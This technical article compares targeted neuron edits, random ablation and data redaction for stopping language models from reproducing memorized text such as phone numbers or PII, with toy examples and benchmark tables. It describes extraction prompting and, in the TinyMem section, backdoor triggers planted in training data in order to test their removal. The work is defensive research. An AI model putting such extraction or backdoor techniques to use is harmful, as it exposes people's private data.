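# Reducing memorized output in AI models: targeted edits compared with random ablation and data redaction

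## Memorized output and three ways to reduce it

Large language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. This does little harm when the passage is a software licence or a Bible verse, but it may also be a stranger's phone number, a page of a copyrighted novel, or the answers to a test that somebody later uses to grade the model. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training data, an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. Image generators can also reproduce pictures from their training data.

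Developers can reduce memorized output before training by deleting sensitive text from the data (redaction). After training, they can change the parts of the network that seem to produce a given passage (a targeted edit) or, much more crudely, switch off parts at random (random ablation). Whether targeted edits work better than the two simpler methods depends heavily on what counts as a memorized passage and how one tests for it.

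### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. A decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same text every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the output varies from run to run.

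In this loop, the model has only its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and does not look anything up. It outputs a memorized sequence because those weights make each token in the sequence, in turn, the most likely next token.

### Testing for a memorized sequence

The usual test for memorization is to give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it reproduces what follows. Carlini and colleagues define a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains *s* preceded by a *k*-token string *p*, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. They fix *s* at 50 tokens and vary the length of *p*. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, call a sequence *k*-extractable if the model, given its first *k* tokens, generates the next *k* verbatim. They set *k* at 32.

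For example, let *k* = 4 and suppose the training data contains the line "Ring Marta Voss on 555 0142 after six", with each word or group of digits treated as one token. The tester supplies "Ring Marta Voss on". At each step, the most probable next token matches the training line: "555" at 0.40, "0142" at 0.93, "after" at 0.51, and "six" at 0.46, just ahead of "five" at 0.44. Greedy decoding therefore reproduces all four tokens, so the line is 4-extractable. Sampling produces the same four tokens with probability 0.40 × 0.93 × 0.51 × 0.46, or about 9%.

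If an edit swaps the last two probabilities, "five" becomes the most likely, at 0.46, and the line is no longer 4-extractable. The edit would look successful in a study that counts extractable sequences. Yet Marta's phone number still comes out in full, and sampling still yields the complete line about 8% of the time. Exact matching under greedy decoding is clear and takes little compute, but a tiny shift in probabilities can change the result. Researchers therefore also use several softer measures, though each misses some cases.

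One option is to count near copies as memorized. BLEU, a score from translation research, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) count a continuation as memorized if its BLEU score against the true continuation exceeds 0.75. With this rule they found up to twice as many memorized examples as with exact matching. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it may count both too many cases and too few. By standard four-gram BLEU, a 20-token copy with one wrong token in the middle scores about 0.86, and a copy with two wrong tokens well apart scores about 0.71. A passage with two harmless substitutions, such as "&" for "and", can therefore drop out of the count, while a passage that has lost its only sensitive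 token can still be included, so the rule suits a paragraph from a novel better than a phone number.

The proportion of matching tokens needs no threshold. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) divides the number of correct tokens in the greedy continuation by the continuation's length, so a score of 1 is equivalent to *k*-extractability. The edited model above scores 3/4. But because tokens are compared position by position, one extra comma near the start shifts every later token out of place, and the score drops sharply even though the text reads nearly the same.

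*LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove information from trained models, avoids the shift by teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the true preceding tokens at every position, regardless of what it would have written. Because this corrects each error before the model continues, it can overstate what the model would reproduce unaided. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, screened text with teacher forcing and found 6,831 candidate passages for the open model OLMo-7B. Only 634 of these, about 9%, passed a second check in which the model had to generate 20 tokens from the prefix alone. The second check also used a stricter BLEU threshold (0.75 instead of 0.5), so teacher forcing does not account for the whole drop.

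Extraction strength measures how much of a passage the tester must supply before the model completes the rest. For a continuation of *T* tokens, let *k\** be the smallest number of its tokens that the tester has to supply. The score is 1 − *k\**/*T*, so it is 1 when the prompt alone produces the whole continuation. Suppose a different edit makes the model write "her" where "555" used to come first, but leaves the rest of the line intact. The line is then not 4-extractable, but the model still finishes it once the tester types "555". So *k\** is 1, and extraction strength is 0.75, which is high because the edit blocked only the first token.

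The same score, extraction strength, fails on the swap of "six" and "five". Every prefix the tester supplies leads to the same wrong last word, so *k\** equals *T* and the score is 0, as if the model had forgotten the whole line. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes this weakness and treats extraction strength as a lower bound on memorization. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software suite for comparing removal methods, includes both extraction strength and token matching, which helps because they tend to fail on different cases.

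To test for privacy leaks, a tester can check only whether the model outputs the personal detail and ignore the surrounding prose. *LACUNA* reports results separately for four kinds of PII (personally identifiable information), including email addresses. PII extraction would correctly classify the swapped ending as a full leak of the number, but it is useless for copyright and can count a good guess as memorization. For *Hubble*, a suite of models built for memorization research, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted synthetic biographies with nine attributes each into the training data. They chose names to suit the nationalities, so a model could infer many of the nationalities without having memorized any of the biographies, but it could not infer a random identification string.

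All of these measures depend on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of the sequences in a test set weighted towards repeated text when they gave the 6-billion-parameter model 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they gave it 450. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", and the first 824 when prompted with "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159". *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tested the effect of context directly by holding a prefix and its continuation fixed and placing a related document, an unrelated document or nothing in front of them. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that the text is gone, and a suppressed sequence may well reappear under another prompt or decoding method.

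Lists of memorized text can also be an unreliable baseline. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-tested sequences from a published list of 32-extractable text on the same models, the open Pythia family. About 10–20% failed, though only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and code. Before crediting a mitigation with removing a tenth of the listed sequences, researchers therefore need to check that the unmodified model still produces them on the same machine.

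### Repeated, rare and predictable text

Repetition is the best-known cause of memorization. Carlini and colleagues grouped passages by how often they occur in the training data, from 2 to about 900 times, and the share they could extract from the model rose steadily with the logarithm of the count. That share also rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. These correlations don't rule out that repeated text is memorable for some other reason. Wei and colleagues resolved much of this uncertainty by randomly assigning texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They found that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a model memorizes a password better when it appears once in a small corpus than when it appears once in a large one.

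Models also memorize text that appears only a few times in their training data. Prashanth and colleagues call this recollection, and they use recitation for the memorization of sequences with at least six duplicates. Recitation accounts for most of the memorized text at every model size they studied, but recollection grows faster as models get larger, from 4.49% of memorized examples in a 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in a 12-billion-parameter one.

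Eichin and colleagues propose an explanation for why some sequences need repetition and others do not. Each training step changes the weights to lower the loss (the prediction error) on the current batch of text. The researchers measured the cosine between the step that a sequence induces and the direction that lowers its own loss, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Recited sequences averaged 0.3 to 0.4, recollected ones about 0.25, and sequences that the model never memorized about 0.18. The model therefore learns well from each appearance of either memorized kind. Steps from other text tend to raise the loss on recited sequences, which the model then forgets unless they appear again. For recollected sequences this effect is close to zero, so the model can retain them after one appearance. The explanation fits the data well, but it rests on 32 sequences per group and on simulated training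 steps.

A test set needs both kinds of sequence, since a mitigation that works on one may not work on the other. It should exclude text that is merely predictable. A model that sees "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2" can continue the sequence correctly because it has learned to count, even if the exact string never occurred in training. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction. Carlini and colleagues estimated its extent by prompting GPT-2 XL, which was trained on a different dataset, with passages from the Pile. GPT-2 XL completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. The passages GPT-2 XL completed correctly were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

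Predictable text distorts a comparison of remedies in two ways. An edit that stops the model from completing a number sequence is recorded as suppressing a memory, when it has actually damaged the model's ability to count. Redaction appears to fail on such text because the model can regenerate the deleted string from the pattern.

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) planted small errors in regular training sequences to distinguish memorizing a sequence from learning its rule. For instance, they might follow 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 with 11 instead of 12. A model that gives 11 at that point has learned the altered sequence rather than the rule. The test is artificial, since the text that models leak in practice is rarely a number sequence with an error in it. With natural text, researchers have to filter the data instead. Eichin and colleagues removed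 repeating patterns and code, and added control sequences that have similar duplicate counts but that the model does not reproduce.

### The parts of the network

The models in these studies are transformers, which keep one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer reads that vector and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then the scores into probabilities.

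Two kinds of part write to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one; this is how "Marta Voss" can influence what comes after "on". MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. Hakimi and colleagues write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(**h**) = Σᵢ aᵢ(**h**) **v**ᵢ

Here **h** is the layer's input vector. The activation aᵢ is a single number that depends on **h** and sets how strongly neuron *i* contributes in the current context. The output vector **v**ᵢ is the same in every context and determines what the neuron contributes.

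Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and its output vector raises the score of "555" by 1.5 and the score of "Monday" by 0.5 per unit of activation. Leaving later layers aside, the neuron adds 3 to "555" and 1 to "Monday". Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average, which changes both contributions. An edit to the output vector can be designed to change the contribution to "555" while preserving the one to "Monday". Neurons commonly take part in several unrelated features, which researchers call superposition. This is one reason to expect collateral damage, meaning worse performance on text that the intervention was not meant to affect.

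Instead of whole neurons, an edit can disable an entire attention head or single weights, which are the individual entries in the matrices that make up heads and neurons. Eichin and colleagues find that both MLP layers and attention heads take part in recalling memorized text, so there are many components to edit and no obvious place to start.

### The three measures

| | Targeted edit | Random ablation | Redaction |
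|---|---|---|---|
| What one must know | A sequence that the model reproduces, and which components contribute to it | How many components to disable | What sensitive text looks like |
| What one must have | The weights | The weights | The training data |
| When it acts | After training | After training | Before training |
| What it changes | Components that localization has selected | Components that chance has selected | The text, and through it the whole trained model |

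Localization here means ranking components by how much they seem to contribute to a memorized sequence. Someone has to find such a sequence first, so a targeted edit repairs known leaks but is not guaranteed to prevent unknown ones. Redaction does not require finding a memorized sequence first. A filter that masks email addresses covers even those no one would have tried to extract, but it misses anything it does not recognise.

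Sakarvadia and colleagues call redaction the straightforward method but say it seldom suffices, because auditing a web-scale dataset completely is rarely feasible and retraining a model from scratch after each new leak is far too expensive. They want a mitigation to stop verbatim reproduction, preserve performance on unrelated tasks, run quickly, and work with any model or data. Redaction before the first training run may meet these criteria quite well, but after a leak it is too slow because it requires retraining. That delay is the main reason people try to edit weights instead.

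Output filters are another option, and they leave the model unchanged. For example, the MemFree decoder of Ippolito and colleagues blocks any token that would complete a run of tokens from the training data.

### Random ablation as a control and as a mitigation

Random ablation has two roles in this literature. The more common is as a control for claims about mechanism. Suppose a researcher zeroes 20 neurons identified by a localization method, and the model stops reproducing 80 of 100 memorized sequences. Those neurons may carry the sequences, or zeroing any 20 neurons might have had the same effect. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher can instead zero 20 other neurons, chosen at random but matched to the localized ones in whatever else could explain the effect, such as their layer. If the model stops reproducing only 3 sequences, the choice of neurons mattered, but if it stops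 reproducing 75, the choice made little difference.

Hakimi and colleagues ran controls on OLMo-7B and found that interventions on random neurons suppressed far less memorized output than their targeted updates. This supports the view that the choice of neurons matters for their method. Because a control has to be small enough to match the edit, these results don't show whether random ablation on a larger scale would be an acceptable remedy.

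When random ablation is used as a mitigation in its own right, it need not be limited to 20 neurons. An engineer would ablate more neurons until the memorized sequences stopped appearing, then check what else had stopped working. The relevant comparison is therefore how much memorized output each method suppresses for the same drop in performance on ordinary text, regardless of how many components it changes. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is a common measure of that performance, and lower values mean better prediction.

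Confusing random ablation's role as a control with its role as a remedy leads to errors. A small random ablation that suppresses no memorized output may be a good control, but it provides little evidence about whether random ablation works as a remedy. A very large one can suppress all memorized output because the model no longer writes coherent text, so this result shouldn't be taken as evidence that the localized neurons matter no more to memorization than others.

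## How targeted methods choose and change components

A targeted edit requires choosing how to score the components, how many of the top scorers to select, and how to change them. Researchers usually publish all three parts together as one named method, but parts from different methods are largely interchangeable, and each can fail separately. An edit based on good scores can still remove something the model needs for ordinary text, and a drastic enough edit can suppress a memorized sequence even when the scores are poor.

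### Scoring neurons one at a time

Most scores start from the model's loss on the memorized text. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, split a sequence *x* into a prefix *p* and a suffix *s* of *T* tokens, and define the memorization loss as

L(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log P(*s*ₜ | *p*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁)

The model's loss on a memorized sequence is near zero when the model gives every correct token a probability close to 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall.

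The most literal way to score a neuron is to switch it off and see how far the loss goes up. Chang and colleagues call this Zero-Out:

score(*i*) = L(*x*) with neuron *i* at zero − L(*x*) with the network intact

Zero-Out scores are easy to interpret, but computing them takes a separate run of the model for each neuron. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, so scoring them all for a single sequence takes 307,200 runs. Zero-Out also underrates redundant neurons. If either of two neurons alone is enough for the model to produce a token, switching off just one barely changes the loss, so both get low scores.

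A much cheaper score uses the size of each neuron's contribution. With aᵢ for the activation and **v**ᵢ for the output vector, as before, it is

score(*i*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ |aᵢ,ₜ| ‖**v**ᵢ‖

One run of the model scores every neuron. But the formula ignores direction, so a neuron that strongly promotes a wrong token scores as high as one that promotes the right token just as strongly.

Integrated gradients take direction into account. The gradient tells us how much the output would change if a neuron's activation moved slightly. Measured only at the neuron's actual activation, it can mislead, because a model that is already certain of the next token hardly reacts to small changes, even in a neuron that it relies on. The method therefore scales a layer's activations **a** up from zero to their actual values and accumulates the gradient along the way:

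score(*i*) = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(α**a**)/∂aᵢ dα

Here F is the output of interest, such as the probability of the correct token. In practice a sum replaces the integral, and each step of the sum needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which can be slow. When Sakarvadia and colleagues timed complete edits on a tiny four-layer model, integrated gradients took 5,552 seconds, Zero-Out 33 seconds and activation size 0.28 seconds.

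### Learned masks

Instead of scoring neurons separately, one can train a mask over all of them together. A mask is a list of numbers mᵢ between 0 and 1, one for each neuron, which multiply the activations. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only the mask. In Slimming, which Chang and colleagues adapted from work on shrinking networks, training minimizes

L(*x*) + λ Σᵢ |mᵢ|

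The first term keeps the model reproducing the sequence, while the second pushes mask values towards zero. The constant λ sets the trade-off between loss and mask size. Mask values stay high for neurons the model needs to reproduce the sequence, so mᵢ serves as the score.

Slimming tends to leave most values somewhere between 0 and 1, although the eventual edit will either keep a neuron or drop it. A neuron that ended training at 0.4 may behave quite differently at 0. Hard Concrete, another method from network pruning, pushes the values to the two ends. It draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 for each neuron and computes

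*s* = σ((log(*u*/(1 − *u*)) + log α)/β)

*m* = min(1, max(0, *s*(ζ − γ) + γ))

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts α, and a small β makes values of *s* near 0 or 1 more likely. The second line stretches the range a little past both ends and clips off what sticks out. With γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, for example, an *s* of 0.05 becomes −0.04, which clips to exactly 0. The penalty depends on the expected number of neurons left on instead of the sum of the mask values.

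A training step for either mask takes about as much computation as an ordinary step of gradient descent, regardless of the number of neurons. Sakarvadia and colleagues completed an edit of Pythia-6.9B in 58 seconds with Hard Concrete and 6 seconds with Slimming.

Chang and colleagues train their masks to preserve the model's ability to produce a sequence with as few neurons as possible. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead train a mask to make the model worse at predicting PII while keeping it good at predicting other text and switching off as few neurons as possible. The two goals can select different neurons. If two groups of neurons can each produce a phone number without the other, a mask trained to preserve the number may select only one group, and switching off that group would still leave the other able to produce it.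 A mask trained to make the model worse at predicting the number has to switch off both groups to stop the model from producing it.

### A toy network with three neurons

Suppose only three neurons determine what comes after "on" in the earlier line "Ring Marta Voss on 555 0142 after six". The candidates are "555", "0800" and "Monday". The same neurons also handle an ordinary sentence, "The helpline is on 0800…".

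| Neuron | Activation after "Ring Marta Voss on" | Activation after "The helpline is on" | Effect on token scores per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (phone numbers in general) | 4 | 4 | "555" +1, "0800" +1.25 |
| B (Marta's number) | 1 | 0 | "555" +2 |
| C (weekdays) | 1 | 1 | "Monday" +4 |

After Marta's name, the model gives "555" a score of 6, "0800" a score of 5 and "Monday" a score of 4. These scores convert to a 67% probability for "555", so the model leaks the start of her number. In the helpline sentence, the same tokens score 4, 5 and 4, and the model correctly ranks "0800" first, at 58%.

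Zero-Out gives neuron A the highest score for the memorized line, 1.74, compared with 1.14 for B and −0.09 for C. Zeroing A stops the leak, as "555" drops to 12% and the model writes "Monday" instead. But the model now also writes "The helpline is on Monday", because "0800" falls from 58% to under 2% in that sentence. Zeroing B also stops the leak, cutting "555" to 21%, below "0800", and leaves the helpline sentence unchanged.

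The score correctly identifies A as the largest contributor to the memorized line, but it doesn't measure what else A does. Ranking by activation size is worse. The activations are 6.4 for A, 4 for C and 2 for B, so C, the weekday neuron, ranks above B, even though C works against the leak and B is the only neuron an engineer could safely remove.

### How many components to select

Chang and colleagues select the same percentage of neurons in every layer except the lowest, where ablation damages memorized text indiscriminately. In GPT2-XL, spreading the ablation over 47 layers erased the target sequence much more effectively than ablating the same number of neurons in any single layer except the lowest. An edit confined to one layer is therefore likely to miss much of what produces a memorized sequence. But a fixed percentage per layer treats the layers as equally important, so the method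 can select a mediocre neuron in one layer over a strong one in another.

With a learned mask, the strength of the penalty determines how many neurons are switched off. Chen and colleagues varied it on European Court of Human Rights cases and had to switch off about 3.5% of neurons to bring the model's accuracy on PII close to zero. Accuracy on other text began to fall at 2%. They chose an intermediate setting, which for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters cut token accuracy on PII from 63% to 20% and accuracy on other text from 80% to 75%. On this evidence, switching off enough neurons to remove all the PII also lowers accuracy on other text, so the choice of cut-off is partly a decision about how much damage to accept.

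### Changing the selected components

The simplest change is to set a neuron's activation to zero. Wu and colleagues' DEPN method (2023) does this to "privacy neurons". As Chang and colleagues describe it, DEPN uses integrated gradients to find a shared set of neurons behind private data in BERT, an older language model that Wu and colleagues had further trained on emails from the energy company Enron. In *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such methods look for neurons behind particular tokens, such as a name or phone number, and neglect the rest of the sentence. This is a limitation when suppressing a copyrighted paragraph, but arguably an advantage when suppressing a phone number.

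Zero can be an unnatural value for a neuron that is always somewhat active. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average instead, which keeps the neuron's usual contribution. If neuron A averages 1, setting it to 1 rather than 0 leaves the probability of "0800" in the helpline sentence at about 6% instead of under 2%. This does less damage, but the model still writes "Monday".

A neuron can also keep part of its activation. Hou and colleagues' method, NeuMuter, works as follows:

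1. It trains a Hard Concrete mask that raises the loss on the text to be forgotten and switches off few neurons.
2. To spare general knowledge, it makes "neighbours" of that text by having BERT replace randomly chosen words, and penalizes the mask for changing the model's predictions on them. The neighbours share the grammar and general sense of the original but lack its specific details.
3. It sorts the mask values and selects neurons from the lowest upwards until their values add up to 5% of the total. That comes to about 1% of neurons.
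4. It multiplies each selected neuron's activation by its mask value, so a neuron with a value of 0.3 keeps 30% of its activation in every context.

The neighbours are useful because they remove the need for the original training data. Hou and colleagues report that on GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, NeuMuter lowered classification accuracy by only 0.1% and caused no loss on dialogue tasks, where gradient ascent on all the weights caused a loss of nearly 7%. NeuMuter sometimes left the target text slightly easier to extract than competing methods did. Hou and colleagues argue that the competing methods made the model forget too much and produce repetitive text.

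Gradient ascent means training in reverse, by changing the weights so that the loss on a sequence goes up. To make it a targeted edit, one confines it to a selected set S of weights and freezes the rest:

θ_S ← θ_S + η ∇_S L(*x*)

where θ_S are the selected weights, η is the step size and ∇_S L is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) applies subset training to GPT-Neo 125M, a model small enough for researchers to study weight by weight. The selected weights can move in any direction and by any amount, so this kind of edit is more flexible than ablation. It is also a worse test of localization, because with that much freedom an edit may succeed in weights that had little to do with the sequence. Chang and colleagues allow only ablation in their own tests for this reason.

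REVS, which Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, built to remove sensitive strings, rewrites what a neuron contributes and leaves its activation alone. It does not target the whole string but only its two rarest tokens, since an attacker needs all of them to recover an email address. For each target token, REVS finds the layers whose output ranks that token highly. Within those layers it takes the most active neurons and, among them, picks those whose output vectors favour the token most. It then edits each chosen vector **n** in three steps:

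1. Multiply **n** by the matrix *U* that turns the model's internal vectors into token scores. The result is a list of how much the neuron promotes every token in the vocabulary.
2. Lower the target token's entry in the list.
3. Convert the list back into a vector with the pseudoinverse of *U*, and store it in place of **n**.

The vocabulary has far more entries than the vector, so the conversion back is only approximate. REVS therefore repeats the steps, setting the token's entry lower each time, until the token ranks low enough. It then edits more neurons until the layer as a whole no longer ranks the token highly or REVS reaches its edit limit.

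In the toy network, a similar edit would lower neuron A's effect on "555" from 1 to 0.5. Marta's "555" would drop to 21%, behind "0800", and the helpline sentence would improve, with "0800" at 71%. The drawback is that neuron A would also give only half as much support to any other number that starts with 555.

A similar side effect occurs in real models. Ashuach and colleagues used REVS to make Llama-3-8B unlearn 50 memorized email addresses. Afterwards, the model reproduced only 66% of the other memorized addresses, which the edit should have left alone. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 62.2 to 61.8. General benchmarks can therefore miss damage to a model's recall of text that resembles the target. Hakimi and colleagues' method, Output Vector Editing, also changes output vectors.

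### Testing the scores: the INJ and DEL benchmarks

In 2023 there was no standard way to tell whether localization had found the right neurons. Researchers mostly cited successful edits as evidence, but a flexible edit can succeed even when localization is poor. Chang and colleagues therefore built two benchmarks and tested the five scoring methods described above on both, with randomly selected neurons as a baseline.

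INJ (for "injection") plants text in known neurons. Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which could not have been in their models' training data. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and trained only the output vectors of a random 1% or 0.1% of its neurons until the model had memorized the sentence almost perfectly. They measured recall, the share of these neurons that each scoring method found.

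DEL (for "deletion") uses text that the models memorized in ordinary training, with 505 sequences for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. For the Pythia models, each sequence has a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. Nobody knows which neurons are responsible for this memorization, so DEL drops the selected neurons and measures how many suffix tokens the model still predicts correctly, both in the target sequence and in the other memorized sequences. The random baseline drops the same number of neurons in each layer.

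| Pythia-2.8B | INJ: planted neurons found (1% planted, 1% selected) | DEL: accuracy on target (0.5% dropped) | DEL: accuracy on other memorized sequences | DEL: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3% | −53.2 points | −10.5 points | 0.56 |
| Slimming | 37.0% | −45.1 | −7.0 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | −30.3 | −2.1 | 0.18 |
| Zero-Out | 10.6% | −25.9 | −2.5 | 0.35 |
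| Activation size | 7.8% | −25.5 | −6.1 | 0.20 |
| Random | 1.0% | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.02 |

All five methods clearly beat chance on both benchmarks, and the learned masks do best. When Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1% of the vectors and selected 0.5% of neurons, Hard Concrete found 87% of the neurons containing it, compared with 0.5% for random selection. Zero-Out's poor results suggest that removing neurons one by one poorly predicts the effect of removing many together, as expected if memorized text is supported redundantly.

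Success at finding planted text on INJ may not carry over to natural memorization, because ordinary training does not confine a sentence to a random handful of vectors. Some of the planted vectors may also not contribute, in which case perfect recall would be the wrong target. The methods rank in much the same order on DEL, which is reassuring.

The random baseline on DEL matches the selected neurons only in number and layer. Ablating the neurons Hard Concrete selected changed perplexity on ordinary text by 0.56, compared with 0.02 for the random neurons, so some of the loss on the target sequence could come from general damage to the model.

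Neither Hard Concrete nor integrated gradients is reliably more precise when the two erase roughly the same amount of the target. Integrated gradients look the most precise in the table because they do little harm to other memorized sequences, but they also erase much less of the target. On Pythia-6.9B, dropping 0.1% of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered the score by 29 points on the target and 3.8 points on the other sequences. Dropping 0.5% chosen by integrated gradients lowered it by 32 and 4.9 points. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the same comparison favours integrated gradients, which lowered the score on the other sequences by 2.1 points, against 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

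No method erased a target sequence without affecting others. In GPT2-XL, dropping the neurons for one postal address made the model worse at reciting other addresses, and there was similar spillover among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggest that the methods may be too blunt to isolate one sequence, or that the model may use the same neurons for related sequences. Consistent with the second explanation, Chen and colleagues found that their masks for two separate sets of dates overlapped heavily, while masks for different categories of PII overlapped less. If related sequences do share neurons, better scores would not solve the problem, and an edit would need another way to protect the text that should stay.

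### BalancedSubnet

Sakarvadia and colleagues build that protection into the selection itself. Their method, BalancedSubnet, selects single weights instead of neurons, and chooses them with two sets of text: the memorized sequences, and a random sample of other sequences to be retained. It minimizes

*w* · L(retained text) − (1 − *w*) · L(memorized text)

where *w* is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The second term rewards a high loss on the memorized text, and the first penalizes any rise in loss on the rest. The procedure runs as follows:

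1. Give every weight in the network a random score.
2. In each layer, temporarily set the weights with the largest scores (in absolute size) to zero. The fraction to remove is fixed in advance.
3. Run a mixed batch of memorized and retained sequences through this reduced network and compute the objective above.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the scores. The weights themselves never change, and those set to zero get their original values back before the next batch.
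5. Repeat for up to 20 passes through the data, then remove the weights with the largest final scores for good.

A weight is either in or out, so a small change in its score usually has no effect. For step 4, BalancedSubnet therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the choice between in and out were smooth.

The toy network shows why the retained text matters. If *w* is 0.5 and the method may remove one neuron, maximizing the loss on Marta's line alone selects A, which raises that loss to 2.14. But removing A also raises the loss on the helpline sentence to 4.04. The balanced objective is therefore +0.95 for A, compared with −0.50 for B and about zero for C. It selects B, which has the lowest value and can be removed without harm.

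Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested Subnet, a version that doesn't use the retained text. On a small arithmetic model, Subnet removed nearly all of one kind of memorized text but cut accuracy from 97% to 62%. BalancedSubnet removed all of it and kept accuracy at 96.8%. However, BalancedSubnet doesn't protect a rare skill that never appears in the retained sample, because that skill has no influence on which weights the method removes.

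### Seventeen strategies on TinyMem

To compare many methods with little compute, Sakarvadia and colleagues trained TinyMem, a collection of small GPT-2-style models with between 418,000 and 9.6 million parameters. They trained some on number sequences and others on Wikipedia text, and deliberately added two kinds of flaw to the training data. One was noise, the small errors described earlier. The other was a backdoor, a trigger after which the training text repeats a single token to the end. A model that has memorized this pattern also repeats the token after the trigger.

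The comparison covers 17 strategies. Three change the original training to discourage memorization, three continue training afterwards on selected data (fine-tuning), and eleven locate and remove neurons or weights. The table gives results for four-layer models in two of the four settings, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is the share of correct tokens on clean number sequences.

| | Numbers with noise: memorized | Accuracy | Time (s) | Wikipedia with backdoor: memorized | Perplexity | Time (s) |
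|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 34.7% | 97.0% | – | 100% | 63.2 | – |
| Fine-tuning on unflawed data | 0% | 97.0% | 25 | 0% | 57.6 | 3,649 |
| Activation size | 0% | 87.4% | 0.3 | 100% | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1% | 94.7% | 0.2 | 100% | 63.0 | 1.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6% | 87.7% | 5,552 | 100% | 63.1 | 2,385 |
| Zero-Out | 29.3% | 92.9% | 33 | 100% | 63.0 | 58 |
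| Subnet | 0.8% | 92.8% | 0.2 | 96.8% | 109.8 | 0.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1% | 96.1% | 6 | 0% | 71.9 | 918 |

BalancedSubnet was the only one of the eleven removal methods to eliminate the Wikipedia backdoor, though it raised perplexity by 14% and took 15 minutes. Hard Concrete did better on backdoors in number sequences, leaving 0.2% memorized with slightly higher accuracy than BalancedSubnet in a twentieth of the time. The three strategies that changed the original training did worst overall. Only one of them suppressed the noise in number sequences with little loss of accuracy, and it failed completely on backdoors in the same kind of data.

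Fine-tuning is the most reliable remedy in Sakarvadia and colleagues' tables, with no memorized text left and no loss of quality in either setting shown above. They conclude that it works but requires too much computation. That objection applies mainly to larger models, since fine-tuning took only 19 seconds longer than BalancedSubnet for the arithmetic model and about an hour longer for the Wikipedia model. Five passes over the training data are practical for a model with a few million parameters, but hardly for one trained on the Pile.

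### Results on Pythia

For larger models, Sakarvadia and colleagues took the 505 sequences that Chang and colleagues had collected for each Pythia model and applied a stricter test, which required the model to reproduce the last 40 tokens exactly. The unmodified 2.8-billion-parameter model did so for 53% of its sequences, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model for 89%. They left out Zero-Out and integrated gradients as too demanding, along with a third method, and did not try fine-tuning. They measured general performance by perplexity on random text from the Pile, so those results can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures for TinyMem.

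| | Pythia-2.8B: memorized | Perplexity | Time (s) | Pythia-6.9B: memorized | Perplexity | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 53.5% | 22.0 | – | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| Slimming | 31.9% | 23.2 | 2 | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7% | 31.8 | 18 | 13.7% | 27.0 | 58 |
| Activation size | 8.9% | 27.9 | 8 | 7.1% | 25.5 | 21 |
| Greedy | 4.4% | 32.4 | 7,546 | 1.4% | 34.6 | 36,314 |
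| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 173 | 3.2% | 29.4 | 415 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 89 | 6.5% | 22.7 | 233 |

Greedy, an older method that also takes retained text into account, removes weights one by one according to their gradients. It suppressed the most text, but on the larger model it took ten hours and raised perplexity by 78%.

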